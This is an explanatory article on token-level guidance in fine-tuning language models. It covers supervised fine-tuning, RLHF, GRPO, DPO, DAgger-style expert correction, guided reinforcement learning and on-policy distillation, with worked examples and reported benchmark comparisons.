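# Token-level guidance from experts and critics in fine-tuning language models

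## What token-level guidance is, and the training methods it builds on

Token-level guidance is a way of fine-tuning language models that provides a training signal for individual tokens, the words or parts of words that a model produces one at a time. Fine-tuning is the further training that turns a general text predictor into a system that follows instructions or solves problems. In much of this training, a person or another model marks only the finished response as good or bad. Token-level guidance comes from an expert, meaning any source that can provide what should come next at a given point, or from a critic, which judges text without having to write the right continuation.

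### Writing as a series of decisions

A language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the text so far. A sampling procedure picks one token and adds it to the text, and the process repeats until the model produces a token that marks the end. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains by reward, has standard terms for this process. The state s is the prefix, which consists of the prompt and the tokens written so far. The model is the policy, and π(a | s) is the probability it assigns to token a after prefix s. A rollout is a complete response that the model writes during training.

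The fit is unusually exact, as Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, point out. Each new prefix is simply the old one with a token added, so chance enters only through the model's own choices. And the log-probability of a whole response y to a prompt x is a sum over its tokens:

log π(y | x) = Σₜ log π(yₜ | sₜ)

where sₜ is the prefix before token yₜ. Training can therefore make a response more or less likely only by way of its tokens, whatever the judge was looking at. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, uses this to write several quite different training methods in one form. Leaving averaging aside, the update to the model is

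Σₜ cₜ ∇ log π(yₜ | sₜ)

Each term makes one token more likely after its prefix if the coefficient cₜ is positive and less likely if it is negative. The size of cₜ sets the strength of the effect. The methods differ in where the text comes from and how they set the coefficients.

For example, a student (the usual name for the model being trained) might answer 5 + 2 × 3 with "5 + 2 = 7, 7 × 3 = 21", when the right answer is 11. The training method then has to set cₜ for each of those tokens.

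### Training on example responses

The oldest method, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), ignores the student's own attempts and trains it to predict the tokens of good responses, with a coefficient of 1 at every position. From the example "2 × 3 = 6, 5 + 6 = 11", it raises the probability of "2" right after the question, then of "×" after "2", and so on to the end. Every token provides a training signal, so SFT is in a sense the simplest kind of token-level guidance, with the writer of the example as the expert.

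The weakness of SFT is that every prefix during training comes from the example. However bad the student's prediction at one position, training replaces it with the correct token before moving to the next. *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) attributes a false sense of confidence in the trained model to this reset. In use, the student continues from its own text, mistakes included. If that text begins "5 + 2 = 7", the student is continuing from a prefix that no correct example contains. In *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023) describe a cascade in which an early error leads to unfamiliar prefixes, where further errors become more likely.

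Some direct evidence for the cascade comes from Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025). In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, they gave models both the knowledge and the plan for a long task, so the models only had to execute it. The models made more mistakes when the context already contained their own earlier ones. Larger models also showed this effect, although letting a model reason before answering reduced it. The experiment tested finished models and does not isolate SFT as the cause, but it suggests that a prefix containing a model's own errors is a distinct kind of prefix and a difficult one to continue from.

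On-policy training uses text the current student wrote, while off-policy training uses text from any other source. *DeepSeekMath* compares the two fairly cleanly by fine-tuning a 1.3-billion-parameter model on sampled solutions that reached the right answer. One version sampled them from the model as it stood after SFT, and the other from the model as it changed during training. The two versions performed similarly early on, when their training text was still nearly the same, but the on-policy version later did better on both mathematics benchmarks. DAgger, an algorithm from robotics and imitation learning, had applied the same idea earlier by asking experts to label the situations a learner gets into.

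### Training on judgements of whole responses

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains on the student's own text and asks people only to compare responses. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) set the pattern at OpenAI. After an initial round of SFT, labellers ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt. The team split each ranking into pairs and trained a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, to score the preferred response in each pair higher. The student then wrote responses, the reward model scored them, and proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusted the student towards higher scores. PPO limits how much an update can gain by shifting a token's probability. A penalty based on KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another,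 kept the student near the SFT model. Without this penalty, the student can drift towards text on which the reward model's scores are unreliable. Labellers preferred the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to the original GPT-3, which was over a hundred times larger.

PPO needs a coefficient for every token, and the reward model supplies one number for the whole response. The quantity that bridges the gap is the advantage:

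A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here V(s) is the policy's expected reward from prefix s, and Q(s, a) is its expected reward if it writes token a next and then continues as usual. A positive advantage means that the token was better than the policy's average choice at that prefix. PPO estimates the advantage using a value model, or critic, which predicts the finished response's score from a prefix. The reward is applied only at the last token, but the KL penalty is applied at every token, so this form of RLHF is less purely response-level than its description suggests.

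*DeepSeekMath* introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which removes the value model. That model is typically about as large as the student, so it takes a lot of memory and compute, and it is hard to train to be accurate at every token when only the last token receives a score. GRPO samples a group of responses to the same prompt (64 in the original experiments). The advantage of a response is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation, and every token in the response receives that advantage. If one of four attempts at the sum is right and earns 1 while the others earn 0, each token of the right attempt gets about +1.73 and each token of a wrong one about −0.58. GRPO also moves the KL term from the reward to the loss. Although crude, the method raised DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a benchmark of competition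 problems.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy directly on preference pairs. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed that the policy can itself serve as the reward model, so training needs neither a separate reward model nor sampling. The loss raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, with both measured against a frozen reference model, and gives the most weight to pairs that the policy currently ranks the wrong way round. In the update from each pair, every token of the preferred response has the same positive coefficient, and every token of the rejected response has the same negative one. With models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as PPO at sentiment control, summarisation and single-turn dialogue.

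### The credit-assignment problem

A response-level score marks all of the earlier answer, "5 + 2 = 7, 7 × 3 = 21", as wrong, although both calculations are correct. The student's mistake is choosing to add first, and the first "=" is the token that commits it to that choice. The opening "5 + 2" is harmless, because the student could still have copied out the whole expression and multiplied first. Working out which tokens made a response good or bad is the problem of credit assignment. *On-Policy Distillation*, a post from the AI company Thinking Machines, uses a similar mistake to show that a student told only that "21" is wrong cannot tell whether it got the order of operations or the arithmetic wrong.

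An ideal signal would look like the advantage. Suppose that after "5 + 2" the student writes "=" 60% of the time and "×" 40% of the time, and that it never reaches the correct answer, 11, after "=" but does so 75% of the time after "×". Its average chance of success at that prefix is then 0.3, so the advantage is −0.3 for "=" and +0.45 for "×". Every token after "=" has an advantage of zero, since the student can no longer succeed. GRPO would give the same −0.58 to the "=" and to the later "7 × 3 = 21", which did not cause the failure.

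Response-level training, which weights every token by the final reward, gives the correct update on average, as the derivation that Shen and colleagues set out shows. Sound multiplication appears in both right and wrong answers, so over many rollouts the undeserved updates tend to cancel. However, the updates have high variance, and it takes many rollouts to average out the noise. The number needed rises with the length of the response, while a right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit of information at any length. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) puts typical responses at around 500 tokens for easy school mathematics and at 10,000 to more than 30,000 for hard competition problems. Software agents can go well beyond 100,000 tokens, and a single wrong tool call near the start then receives the same penalty as dozens of correct actions after it.

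### Who guides, in what form, and on whose text

Most methods for token-level guidance differ in three ways, one of which is the source of the guidance. An expert given the prefix "5 + 2" can specify that "×" should come next. A value model cannot specify the next token, but its predicted value should fall when "=" appears. A reward model that scores tokens may give "=" a low score based on what it has learned from human preferences. Reward models usually score complete responses, and Zhang (2025), in *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications*, warns that their scores for unfinished responses are inaccurate because partial text lies outside their training data. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Preference-grounded Token-level Guidance for Language Model Fine-tuning*, instead trained a model to give token rewards that, once combined, reproduce the preference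 ranking of whole texts.

Guidance can also take the form of a single token, a probability for every possible token, or a number. These forms carry different amounts of information. A low number for "=" makes the student less likely to write it but doesn't indicate what to write instead. A correct token provides a replacement, and a full distribution also ranks the alternatives. A language model can supply a full distribution with little extra computation. An expert that provides one is called a teacher, and training a student to match the teacher's probabilities is called distillation.

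Finally, it matters whose text the guidance applies to. The same teacher can supply the same kind of probabilities on its own responses, as in ordinary distillation, or on the student's, as in on-policy distillation. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, take a strict view and count even text from an earlier version of the student as off-policy. *When Teacher Guidance Misleads* (2026) lists Qwen3, MiMo and GLM-5 among the language models whose developers have adopted on-policy distillation.

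| Method | Signal | Density | Source of text |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | The example's next token | Every token | People or another model (off-policy) |
| RLHF with PPO | Reward-model score | One score per response, plus a KL penalty at every token | Student (on-policy) |
| DPO | Which of two responses is better | One comparison per pair | Fixed set of responses (off-policy) |
| Ordinary distillation | Teacher's probabilities | Every token | Teacher or a fixed dataset (off-policy) |
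| On-policy distillation | Teacher's probabilities | Every token | Student (on-policy) |
| Token-reward methods | A learned score | Every token | Usually the student (on-policy) |

A signal given at every token can still be wrong at every token. A teacher that easily solves the sum from scratch may give little useful guidance after "5 + 2 = 7".

### Forward and reverse KL

Matching a distribution requires a measure of mismatch, and the common one is KL divergence. Let T(a) be the teacher's probability for token a at some prefix and S(a) the student's. The forward KL is

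KL(T ‖ S) = Σₐ T(a) log [T(a) / S(a)]

and the reverse KL is

KL(S ‖ T) = Σₐ S(a) log [S(a) / T(a)]

with both sums running over the vocabulary. Either one is zero when the two distributions agree. The difference is in the weights. Forward KL averages over the teacher's choices, so it is large when the student neglects a token that the teacher often uses. Reverse KL averages over the student's choices and is large when the student favours a token that the teacher hardly ever would.

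Suppose the teacher starts its answer to the sum with "2" half the time (going straight to 2 × 3) and with "5" the other half (copying out the expression first), while the student starts with "5" 99 times in 100. Forward KL, in natural logarithms, is about 1.61, and it grows without limit as the student's probability for "2" approaches zero. Reverse KL is about 0.64 and cannot exceed 0.69, even if the student never starts with "2". Training on forward KL therefore pushes the student to cover everything the teacher might write, whereas with reverse KL the student can settle on one acceptable way to answer.

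The standard methods use both directions of KL. SFT minimises forward KL with a teacher that puts all its probability on the example's token a, because the formula then reduces to −log S(a). The penalty in RLHF is a reverse KL with the SFT model as the teacher, and PPO estimates it from the tokens the student generates.

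## Experts who correct the model along its own text

The idea of correcting a student along its own text comes from imitation learning, the study of how to train a system, often a robot, to copy an expert's decisions. Its simplest method, the counterpart of SFT, trains the student on recordings of the expert. Work from around 2010 explained why this can fail and what an expert must be able to do to help. Most of that theory also applies to text.

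### How errors compound, and what DAgger changes

Suppose a response has T tokens, a mistake costs at most 1 per token, and the student disagrees with the expert at a fraction ε of the expert's own prefixes. In the worst case, the cascade described earlier makes the student go wrong at every position after its first disagreement. Each of the T positions therefore has a chance of about ε of setting off up to T mistakes. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the resulting bound as

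J(student) ≤ J(expert) + εT²

where J is the expected total cost of a response. The bound is tight, in that there are problems where the cost really does grow with the square of the length. For a 500-token response and an error rate of 1 in 1,000, isolated mistakes would average half a mistake per response. If the first mistake ruins everything after it, the average is about 107.

DAgger (short for dataset aggregation) starts by training the student on the expert's recordings. The student then acts on its own, and the expert labels every state the student reaches by giving the action it would take there. The algorithm adds these labels to all the earlier data, trains the student again on the whole collection, and repeats the cycle. If the student has written "5 + 2 = 7" in answer to 5 + 2 × 3, the expert has to give the best next token after that text, including the mistake. In the early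 rounds, the expert can also take some of the actions, because a poor student wastes time in states that a better one would never visit.

The improved bound is

J(student) ≤ J(expert) + uTε

Here ε is the rate of disagreement on the student's own prefixes, and u is the most that one wrong token can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The proof replaces the expert with the student one token at a time. It starts with a response written entirely by the expert, then has the student write the first token, then the first two, and so on, with the expert writing the rest each time. Each replacement changes the cost only where the two disagree, and then it adds at most u. With the numbers above and u = 5, the extra cost is at most 2.5, compared with 250 under the first bound.

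The improvement depends most on whether the expert can recover from the student's mistakes. An expert that can follow "5 + 2 = 7" with a remark that multiplication comes first keeps u small. If the format doesn't allow corrections, one wrong token can spoil the rest of the response, u can be as large as T, and the bound is no better than for plain imitation. The student must also be able to agree with the expert on the student's own prefixes, which may be harder than agreeing on the expert's. Finally, the proof assumes a training procedure whose average loss over many rounds approaches that of the best single policy in hindsight. Ross and colleagues obtain this from a strongly convex loss, which neural networks don't have, so the bound can serve as a guide for language models but isn't guaranteed to hold for them.

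The experiments show the recovery problem. In a kart-racing game with a human expert, a controller trained only on the expert's laps got no better with more laps, because the laps were all alike and none showed how to get back from the edge of the track. A controller trained with DAgger never fell off the track after 15 rounds of training. In Super Mario Bros., the expert always jumped well before an obstacle, so the controller that only imitated it often got stuck against one. The task closest to text was reading handwritten words letter by letter, where each prediction could use the previous letter. Training with the correct previous letter gave 83.6% accuracy and DAgger gave 85.5%. Reading each letter in isolation already gave 82%, so errors had little room to spread.

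### Early versions for text

*Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues, 2015) brought part of this idea to neural text generation. At each position during training, the method randomly gave the model either the true previous token or one the model had produced itself, and the model's own tokens gradually became more likely. On image captions, this raised CIDEr, a measure of overlap with human captions, from 89.5 to 92.1. Using the model's own tokens from the start lowered CIDEr to 49.7.

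Unlike DAgger, scheduled sampling does not ask an expert what should follow the altered prefix. If the reference answer begins "2 ×" and the student has written "5", scheduled sampling still trains it to write "×" next. Huszár (2015), in *How (not) to Train your Generative Model*, showed for two-token sequences that this objective does not lead to the true distribution even with unlimited data. When every prefix comes from the model, the best solution under this objective is to predict each token from its position and ignore the text before it. Huszár suggested that early stopping might partly explain the good captioning results.

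*Search-based Structured Prediction* (Daumé, Langford and Marcu, 2009) introduced SEARN, which is older than both and in one respect closer to the methods below. SEARN treats an output, such as the parts of speech in a sentence, as a series of decisions. It values each decision by completing the output with the current policy and measuring the loss. The policy starts as an expert with access to the correct labels, and each round replaces part of the expert with a trained classifier. Running the current policy many times is slow, so users of SEARN usually let the expert complete the output instead.

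### Letting the expert finish the text

DAgger treats all disagreements with the expert as equally bad. *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2014) illustrates the danger with a car near a cliff. Once the car has gone over the edge, the expert steers straight ahead, which is easy to copy, so a student trained only to agree with the expert may score well by driving off at once.

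Their alternative, AggreVaTe (aggregate values to imitate), uses the expert to evaluate an action by its outcome. The student acts up to a random step and tries an action, then the expert finishes the task. The final cost becomes the training label for that action. In text generation, the student writes a prefix and tries a candidate token, the expert completes the response, and the reward for the completed response is used as the token's value.

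This lets the student outperform the expert. Suppose that after "5 + 2" the expert writes "=" 60% of the time and then always fails, and writes "×" 40% of the time and then gets the right answer in 90% of cases. The expert's average success from that prefix is 0.36. The advantage, calculated as in the previous section but with the expert completing the text, is −0.36 for "=" and +0.54 for "×". A student that copied the expert would usually fail here, but one that follows the advantages always writes "×" and, if it then continues as well as the expert, succeeds 90% of the time.

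*Convergence of Value Aggregation for Imitation Learning* (2018) describes the method as roughly one step of policy improvement starting from the expert. It bounds the cost by

J(student) ≤ J(expert) + T(ε_class + ε_regret)

The second error term shrinks as training goes on. The first compares the expert with the best policy the student could represent, on the states that arise in training. It can be negative, in which case the student can end up better than the expert.

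The weakness of this method is that its values measure how well the expert would finish a response, when in use the student has to finish it. Ross and Bagnell give the example of choosing between a short road along a cliff and a longer, safer one. If the expert can drive the short road, its completions favour that road, even if no policy available to the student can stay on it. In text, an opening that commits the response to a short but difficult proof could get a high value for the same reason. Expert completions are also inefficient, because each one yields a value for a single token, whereas DAgger gets a label for every position in a response. Ross and Bagnell suggest using plain imitation to reach a reasonable policy and then AggreVaTe to refine it.

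The original AggreVaTe stores its data and solves a new fitting problem in each round. *Deeply AggreVaTeD* (Sun, Venkatraman and colleagues, 2017) turns it into a gradient method suitable for neural networks. In the general update from the previous section, the coefficient cₜ becomes the expert's advantage for token yₜ. The paper also shows how much a good expert can speed up learning. In a binary tree of decisions with losses only at the leaves, a learner given exact values from an optimal expert can tell at the first branch which half of the tree to ignore. Its total excess loss then grows with the logarithm of the number of states, while for any reinforcement-learning algorithm it grows at least with the square root of that number. Possible texts also form a tree of this kind, though experts for text are rarely optimal.

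In the AggreVaTeD experiment closest to language, the model parsed handwritten algebra by predicting which symbol each symbol depends on. AggreVaTeD scored 0.924, against 0.813 for supervised learning with the same type of network and 0.256 for reinforcement learning from scratch. The reported spreads for the first two are about 0.1, roughly as large as the gap between them, so that gap is less certain than it looks. The expert used the correct parse, so the model could not outperform it. In two simulated control tasks with imperfect experts, the model beat its expert by 5.8% and 25%.

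An expert's completions can mislead the student, so LOLS (locally optimal learning to search) has the student produce some of them itself. For each completion, it chooses at random between the expert and the current student. *Learning to Search Better than Your Teacher* (Chang, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2015), which presents LOLS, separates the roll-in, the steps before a decision, from the roll-out, the steps after it. If the expert does the roll-in, the student never practises recovering from mistakes. If a poor expert does the roll-out, the student can be left with a choice that a single change would greatly improve. If the student does both, the expert contributes nothing and the problem becomes ordinary reinforcement learning.

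### Reinforcement learning with guided feedback

In *Learning to Generate Better Than Your LLM*, Chang, Brantley and colleagues (2023) applied this scheme to fine-tuning language models and called it reinforcement learning with guided feedback. The expert, which they call the guide, only has to generate text. The approach suits language because copying a prefix is enough to restart a text from that point, whereas a robot can't return to an earlier moment.

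Training repeats the same few steps. One model writes a response to a prompt. The procedure picks a point in that response, keeps the prefix and has a model write from there to the end. A reward function scores the finished text, and the scores feed PPO's value model and update as in RLHF. The algorithms differ in who writes the first part and who finishes:

| Algorithm | Writes the first part | Finishes | Advantage in the update |
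|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Student | Student | Student's |
| PPO++ | Guide or student, at random | Student | Student's |
| AggreVaTeD | Student or guide, at random | Guide | Guide's |
| LOLS | As in both of the above | Student and guide | Weighted sum of the two |
| D²LOLS | AggreVaTeD first, then PPO++ | Guide, later student | Guide's, later student's |

PPO++ addresses exploration by starting a fixed share of the student's texts with prefixes from the guide, because a student that only continues its own prefixes may never reach good texts. Training is otherwise ordinary PPO. Ross and Bagnell had described a similar reversal of AggreVaTe, in which the student continues from states the expert has reached. In theory, PPO++ can approach the best possible policy, provided the guide visits the prefixes that this policy would visit. The guarantee weakens as the ratio of the best policy's probability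 of reaching a given prefix to the guide's increases. That ratio can be enormous for long texts, because the probability of a prefix is the product of the probabilities of all its tokens.

AggreVaTeD has the guide finish the text, trains a value model to predict how well the guide does from each prefix, and trains the student to favour tokens from which the guide would do better than usual. The student can outperform the guide, but the guide's ability to finish the text still limits by how much.

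D²LOLS (direct and differentiable LOLS) runs AggreVaTeD for a set number of iterations, then PPO++ for the rest. The paper's version of LOLS adds the two advantages together in every update. The paper points out that the two can conflict, because the token that most improves on the guide's behaviour may differ from the one that most improves on the student's, and the best token for the sum may be neither. D²LOLS avoids this by switching from one advantage to the other.

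In all the experiments, the guide was the SFT model itself with nucleus sampling, which draws only from the most probable tokens, up to a set share of the total probability. The student and the PPO baseline both started from the same SFT model. The comparison is fair because no method had access to extra knowledge. The experiments therefore test a way of arranging openings and endings, but they don't show what a stronger guide would add.

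The experiments used three tasks. For IMDB, GPT-2 continued the start of a film review for 48 tokens, and a classifier rewarded positive sentiment. For CommonGen, T5-base wrote a sentence containing three to five given concepts, and the reward combined CIDEr-D and SPICE, two measures of similarity to human sentences. For TL;DR, the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J summarised Reddit posts, with a reward model trained on human preferences. The win rate is the share of these summaries that Llama2-13B-chat preferred to human-written references. The ± figures are standard deviations over three training runs. TL;DR had only one run and did not include LOLS or D²LOLS.

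| Method | IMDB sentiment | CommonGen CIDEr-D | CommonGen SPICE | TL;DR reward | TL;DR win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.55 | 14.32 | 31.73 | 5.68 | 44.29% |
| PPO | 0.97 ± 0.01 | 16.91 ± 0.29 | 32.61 ± 0.06 | 6.01 | 54.25% |
| PPO++ | 0.97 ± 0.01 | 16.94 ± 0.53 | 32.75 ± 0.21 | 6.11 | 55.01% |
| AggreVaTeD | 0.95 ± 0.03 | 16.90 ± 0.09 | 32.44 ± 0.02 | 5.93 | 48.98% |
| LOLS | 0.93 ± 0.05 | 16.91 ± 0.22 | 32.80 ± 0.20 | – | – |
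| D²LOLS | 0.97 ± 0.00 | 16.96 ± 0.18 | 32.83 ± 0.09 | – | – |

Every reinforcement-learning method clearly beat SFT, but the gains over PPO are much smaller. Chang and colleagues write that D²LOLS outperformed PPO on all the IMDB measures, but the sentiment scores are equal, and the differences in fluency are within the variation between runs. The SPICE gain on CommonGen is better supported, but it is only 0.22 points. D²LOLS also lost the least quality on prompts with more than three concepts, which may be better evidence that guidance helps where exploration is hard.

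On TL;DR, PPO++ had a win rate 0.76 points higher than PPO's. This doesn't establish a difference, because with 6,550 test posts, sampling error alone is about 0.6 points on each figure. When each model wrote eight summaries and the reward model picked the best, the lead grew to 2.77 points (60.30% against 57.53%). PPO++ also kept more of the SFT model's fluency, and some of its checkpoints matched PPO's reward while staying closer to the SFT model. The results are encouraging, but with a single training run, we can't tell how much of the gap is luck.

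AggreVaTeD is the direct test of expert completions. On all three tasks, it beat the SFT model from which its guide came, as the theory predicts. However, it trailed PPO by more than five points of win rate on TL;DR, so valuing tokens by how an SFT model would finish the text was less useful there than letting the student finish its own. It is also not entirely clear whether the guide or the student wrote the prefixes used in training. The mixing parameter was 1.0 for TL;DR, which means that the guide wrote every prefix under the main description of the algorithm. The appendix's listing for LOLS defines the parameter the other way round, which would mean that the student wrote them all.

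### Expert-written openings in later work

By 2026, expert openings with student endings had also appeared in on-policy distillation. In TrOPD, one example that Song and Zheng describe, the teacher writes the beginning of a response early in training and the student continues it. The teacher's part is then phased out, whereas PPO++ used a fixed share of guide openings throughout. This schedule gradually transfers control to the student, much as scheduled sampling did, but with a teacher that responds to whatever the student has written. TrOPD also adjusts the form of guidance at each token according to how far teacher and student agree, although Song and Zheng caution that agreement does not mean the teacher is right.

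Under their strict definition of on-policy training, when the student restarts from a teacher-written prefix, it chooses the new tokens itself, but the prefix remains off-policy. The prefix can put the student in a promising position that it would seldom reach alone, but it gives no practice in recovering from the student's usual mistakes. Who writes the prefix matters more for agents that use tools, because an expert who steps in partway changes which actions reach the environment and therefore what the student sees afterwards.

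## Scoring each token against an expert model's probabilities

DAgger needs an expert that can label every state the student reaches. A person could hardly do this for a response of several thousand tokens, but another language model can. In on-policy distillation, the student writes a response, and a teacher model computes the probability it would have given each token. Training then moves the student's probabilities on that response towards the teacher's. This requires prompts and a teacher, but no reward model or answer key.

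### The algorithm

In its simplest form, one round of training has four steps:

1. The student samples a response to a prompt and records S(yₜ | sₜ), the probability it gave to each token yₜ after the prefix sₜ.
2. The teacher processes the finished response and returns T(yₜ | sₜ), its own probability for the same token after the same prefix.
3. Each token gets the advantage Aₜ = log [T(yₜ | sₜ) / S(yₜ | sₜ)].
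4. The student updates its weights, with Aₜ as the coefficient cₜ in the general update Σₜ cₜ ∇ log π(yₜ | sₜ).

Training makes a token more likely if the teacher gave it a higher probability than the student did, and less likely if the teacher gave it a lower one. If the two probabilities are equal, the advantage is zero.

Scoring is fast because a language model can process existing text much faster than it can write new text. Writing 1,000 tokens takes 1,000 runs of the model, but when the text already exists, a single run (a forward pass) gives the probabilities at every position. In *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a training step with one teacher of 4 billion parameters took 868 seconds on average. A variant with three scoring models, one of them twice that size, took 1,043 seconds, only 20% longer, because most of the time was spent on the student's writing.

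RLHF programs already contain most of the code for this method, since their KL penalty compares the student's probabilities with those of the SFT model. Thinking Machines notes that replacing the SFT model with a stronger one can be a one-line change. The teacher can also score an unfinished response, so training can use short or partial rollouts, whereas a right-or-wrong reward can't be computed until the response reaches an answer.

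### A worked example

We can use the sum 5 + 2 × 3 again. To keep the numbers simple, we treat the first calculation as a single token and group everything else the models might write there into one alternative.

| First calculation | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 + 2 | 0.60 | 0.05 | −2.48 |
| 2 × 3 | 0.30 | 0.90 | +1.10 |
| Anything else | 0.10 | 0.05 | −0.69 |

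If the student samples "5 + 2", that token gets an advantage of −2.48, the logarithm of 0.05/0.60, and becomes less likely. If it samples "2 × 3", that token becomes more likely. The average advantage over the student's own choices is

0.6 × (−2.48) + 0.3 × 1.10 + 0.1 × (−0.69) ≈ −1.23

which is the reverse KL between student and teacher with its sign changed. The update therefore reduces the reverse KL on average, although any single sample gives only a noisy estimate of it. The forward KL between the same two distributions is about 0.83, and a version of the method that minimised it would pull the student in a somewhat different direction.

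Song and Zheng explain that the penalty on "5 + 2" raises the scores of all the other tokens in proportion to the probability the student already gives them. Here, "2 × 3" receives three quarters of the increase, because the student gives it a probability of 0.3 and the remaining tokens a total of 0.1. If the student had started with a probability of 0.001 for "2 × 3", the penalty would have barely raised its score, and the student would hardly ever have sampled it and received the positive advantage.

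Suppose the student has sampled "5 + 2" and continues with "= 7, 7 × 3 = 21". After "7 × 3 =", the student might give "21" a probability of 0.98 and the teacher 0.95, so the advantage is only −0.03. The answer is wrong, but it follows from the text before it, and the teacher would very probably have written it too. GRPO would penalise "21" as heavily as "5 + 2". If the teacher tends to correct the mistake after "5 + 2 = 7" instead of continuing, "7 × 3" also gets a penalty.

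Thinking Machines shows the same pattern in a real response to a question about ice cubes in a frying pan. The right answer is zero because the ice cubes melt, but a 4-billion-parameter student treated the question as pure arithmetic. The teacher, a 235-billion-parameter model that solves the problem, penalised the tokens that opened the misleading phrases but not the wrong final answer.

The log ratio measures disagreement with the teacher rather than a change in expected reward, so it is not quite the advantage defined earlier. If the teacher usually begins a step with "So" and the student with "Therefore", the log ratio penalizes the student's word even though it makes no difference to the answer. It also penalizes correct solutions that follow a route the teacher seldom takes.

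The basic algorithm also penalizes each token only for its own disagreement with the teacher, not for any disagreement it causes at later tokens. MiniLLM, a 2023 method, counts these later effects. Thinking Machines acknowledges that doing so is more correct mathematically, but left them out because including them did not improve its results.

### From soft targets to the student's own text

Distillation began as a way to transfer the abilities of a large network, or of several networks, to a smaller one. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) trained the small network to match all the probabilities the large one produced, including those for wrong answers. For example, an image of a BMW has a tiny chance of being mistaken for a garbage truck, but that chance is still far larger than the chance of it being mistaken for a carrot. The ratios between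 such probabilities contain information about how the large network generalises. Because these probabilities are often very small, both networks run at a raised temperature during training, which makes the probabilities more even.

On a standard test of handwritten digits, the large network made 67 errors and a small one trained in the usual way made 146. Training the small network to match the large network's probabilities cut its errors to 74. Hinton and colleagues then removed every 3 from the small network's training images. After they used the test set to adjust how readily it chose the label "3", it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It could have learned about 3s only from the probability that the large network gave to "3" on images of other digits.

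Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, applied the idea to machine translation in two ways. In word-level distillation, the student matches the teacher's probabilities at each position of a human translation. In sequence-level distillation, the teacher searches for a highly probable translation of each training sentence, and the student trains on the results as in SFT. The student sees only one of the teacher's translations per sentence, which for German to English accounted for about 1.3% of the teacher's total probability. Sequence-level distillation still did better than word-level distillation from English to German and about as well from Thai to English. The best student ran ten times faster than its teacher with little loss of quality. Developers who fine-tune a model on another model's written solutions use the sequence-level method. In both methods, the student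 trains on prefixes it did not write.

With generalised knowledge distillation (GKD), Agarwal and colleagues applied the teacher's feedback to the student's own text. The two main settings are the fraction λ of training batches that the student writes, from 0 (ordinary distillation on a fixed dataset) to 1 (fully on-policy), and the measure of mismatch, which can be forward KL, reverse KL or a blend of the two. At every position, GKD compares the two models' probabilities for the whole vocabulary and reduces the mismatch directly by gradient descent. It treats the sampled text as fixed, ignoring that a change to the student would also change what it writes. Agarwal and colleagues chose this to keep training stable and reduce computation. They also started from students that had already gone through SFT, because a teacher's feedback is of little use on very poor text.

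The experiments used T5 models, with a teacher of about 3 billion parameters and students of 77 million to 800 million. Averaged over student sizes, fully on-policy GKD improved the starting student 2.1 times as much as the usual distillation methods did in summarisation, 1.7 times as much in translation and 1.9 times as much in school mathematics. In summarisation, GKD with 5% of the articles and no human summaries beat ordinary distillation with all the articles and their summaries. In mathematics, once more than a quarter of the training text came from the student, accuracy generally rose with that share.

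These comparisons are good evidence that the source of the prefixes matters, because the methods started from the same students and used the same teacher. However, the models were weak by current standards, and the mathematics teacher solved only 27.9% of the test problems. Most students also learned only a single task. When the student trained on a broad mix of instructions, the improvement on two general test suites was only 1 to 2 percentage points.

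### Cost compared with reinforcement learning

A result from Alibaba's Qwen3 models drew wide attention to on-policy distillation. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-stage process for the largest models, including two stages of reinforcement learning. Six smaller models skipped this process. They first trained on text written by a teacher model, then wrote their own responses and learned to match the token probabilities that Qwen3-32B or Qwen3-235B-A22B gave for those responses. To measure the benefit of the second phase, the team took an 8-billion-parameter model that had finished the first phase and continued its training with either reinforcement learning or on-policy distillation.

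| Training | AIME'24 | AIME'25 | LiveCodeBench | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First phase only | 55.0% | 42.8% | 42.0% | – |
| + reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 55.5% | 52.9% | 17,920 |
| + on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 65.5% | 60.3% | 1,800 |

AIME is an American mathematics competition for school students, and LiveCodeBench is a test of programming. Distillation scored higher on every benchmark in the comparison with about a tenth of the computing time. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but the comparison covers only one student and only mathematics and programming prompts. The 1,800 hours also exclude the training of the teacher, a larger model that had itself been through the more compute-intensive process, so the figure applies only to developers who already have a suitable teacher.

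The report also argues that distillation, unlike reinforcement learning, widened the range of problems the student could solve at all. After distillation, the share of AIME problems with at least one correct answer in 64 attempts rose from 90.0% to 93.3% for 2024 and from 83.3% to 86.7% for 2025, while reinforcement learning left both figures unchanged. Each year's competition has 30 problems, so the gain is one problem per year, which is too little to establish the claim.

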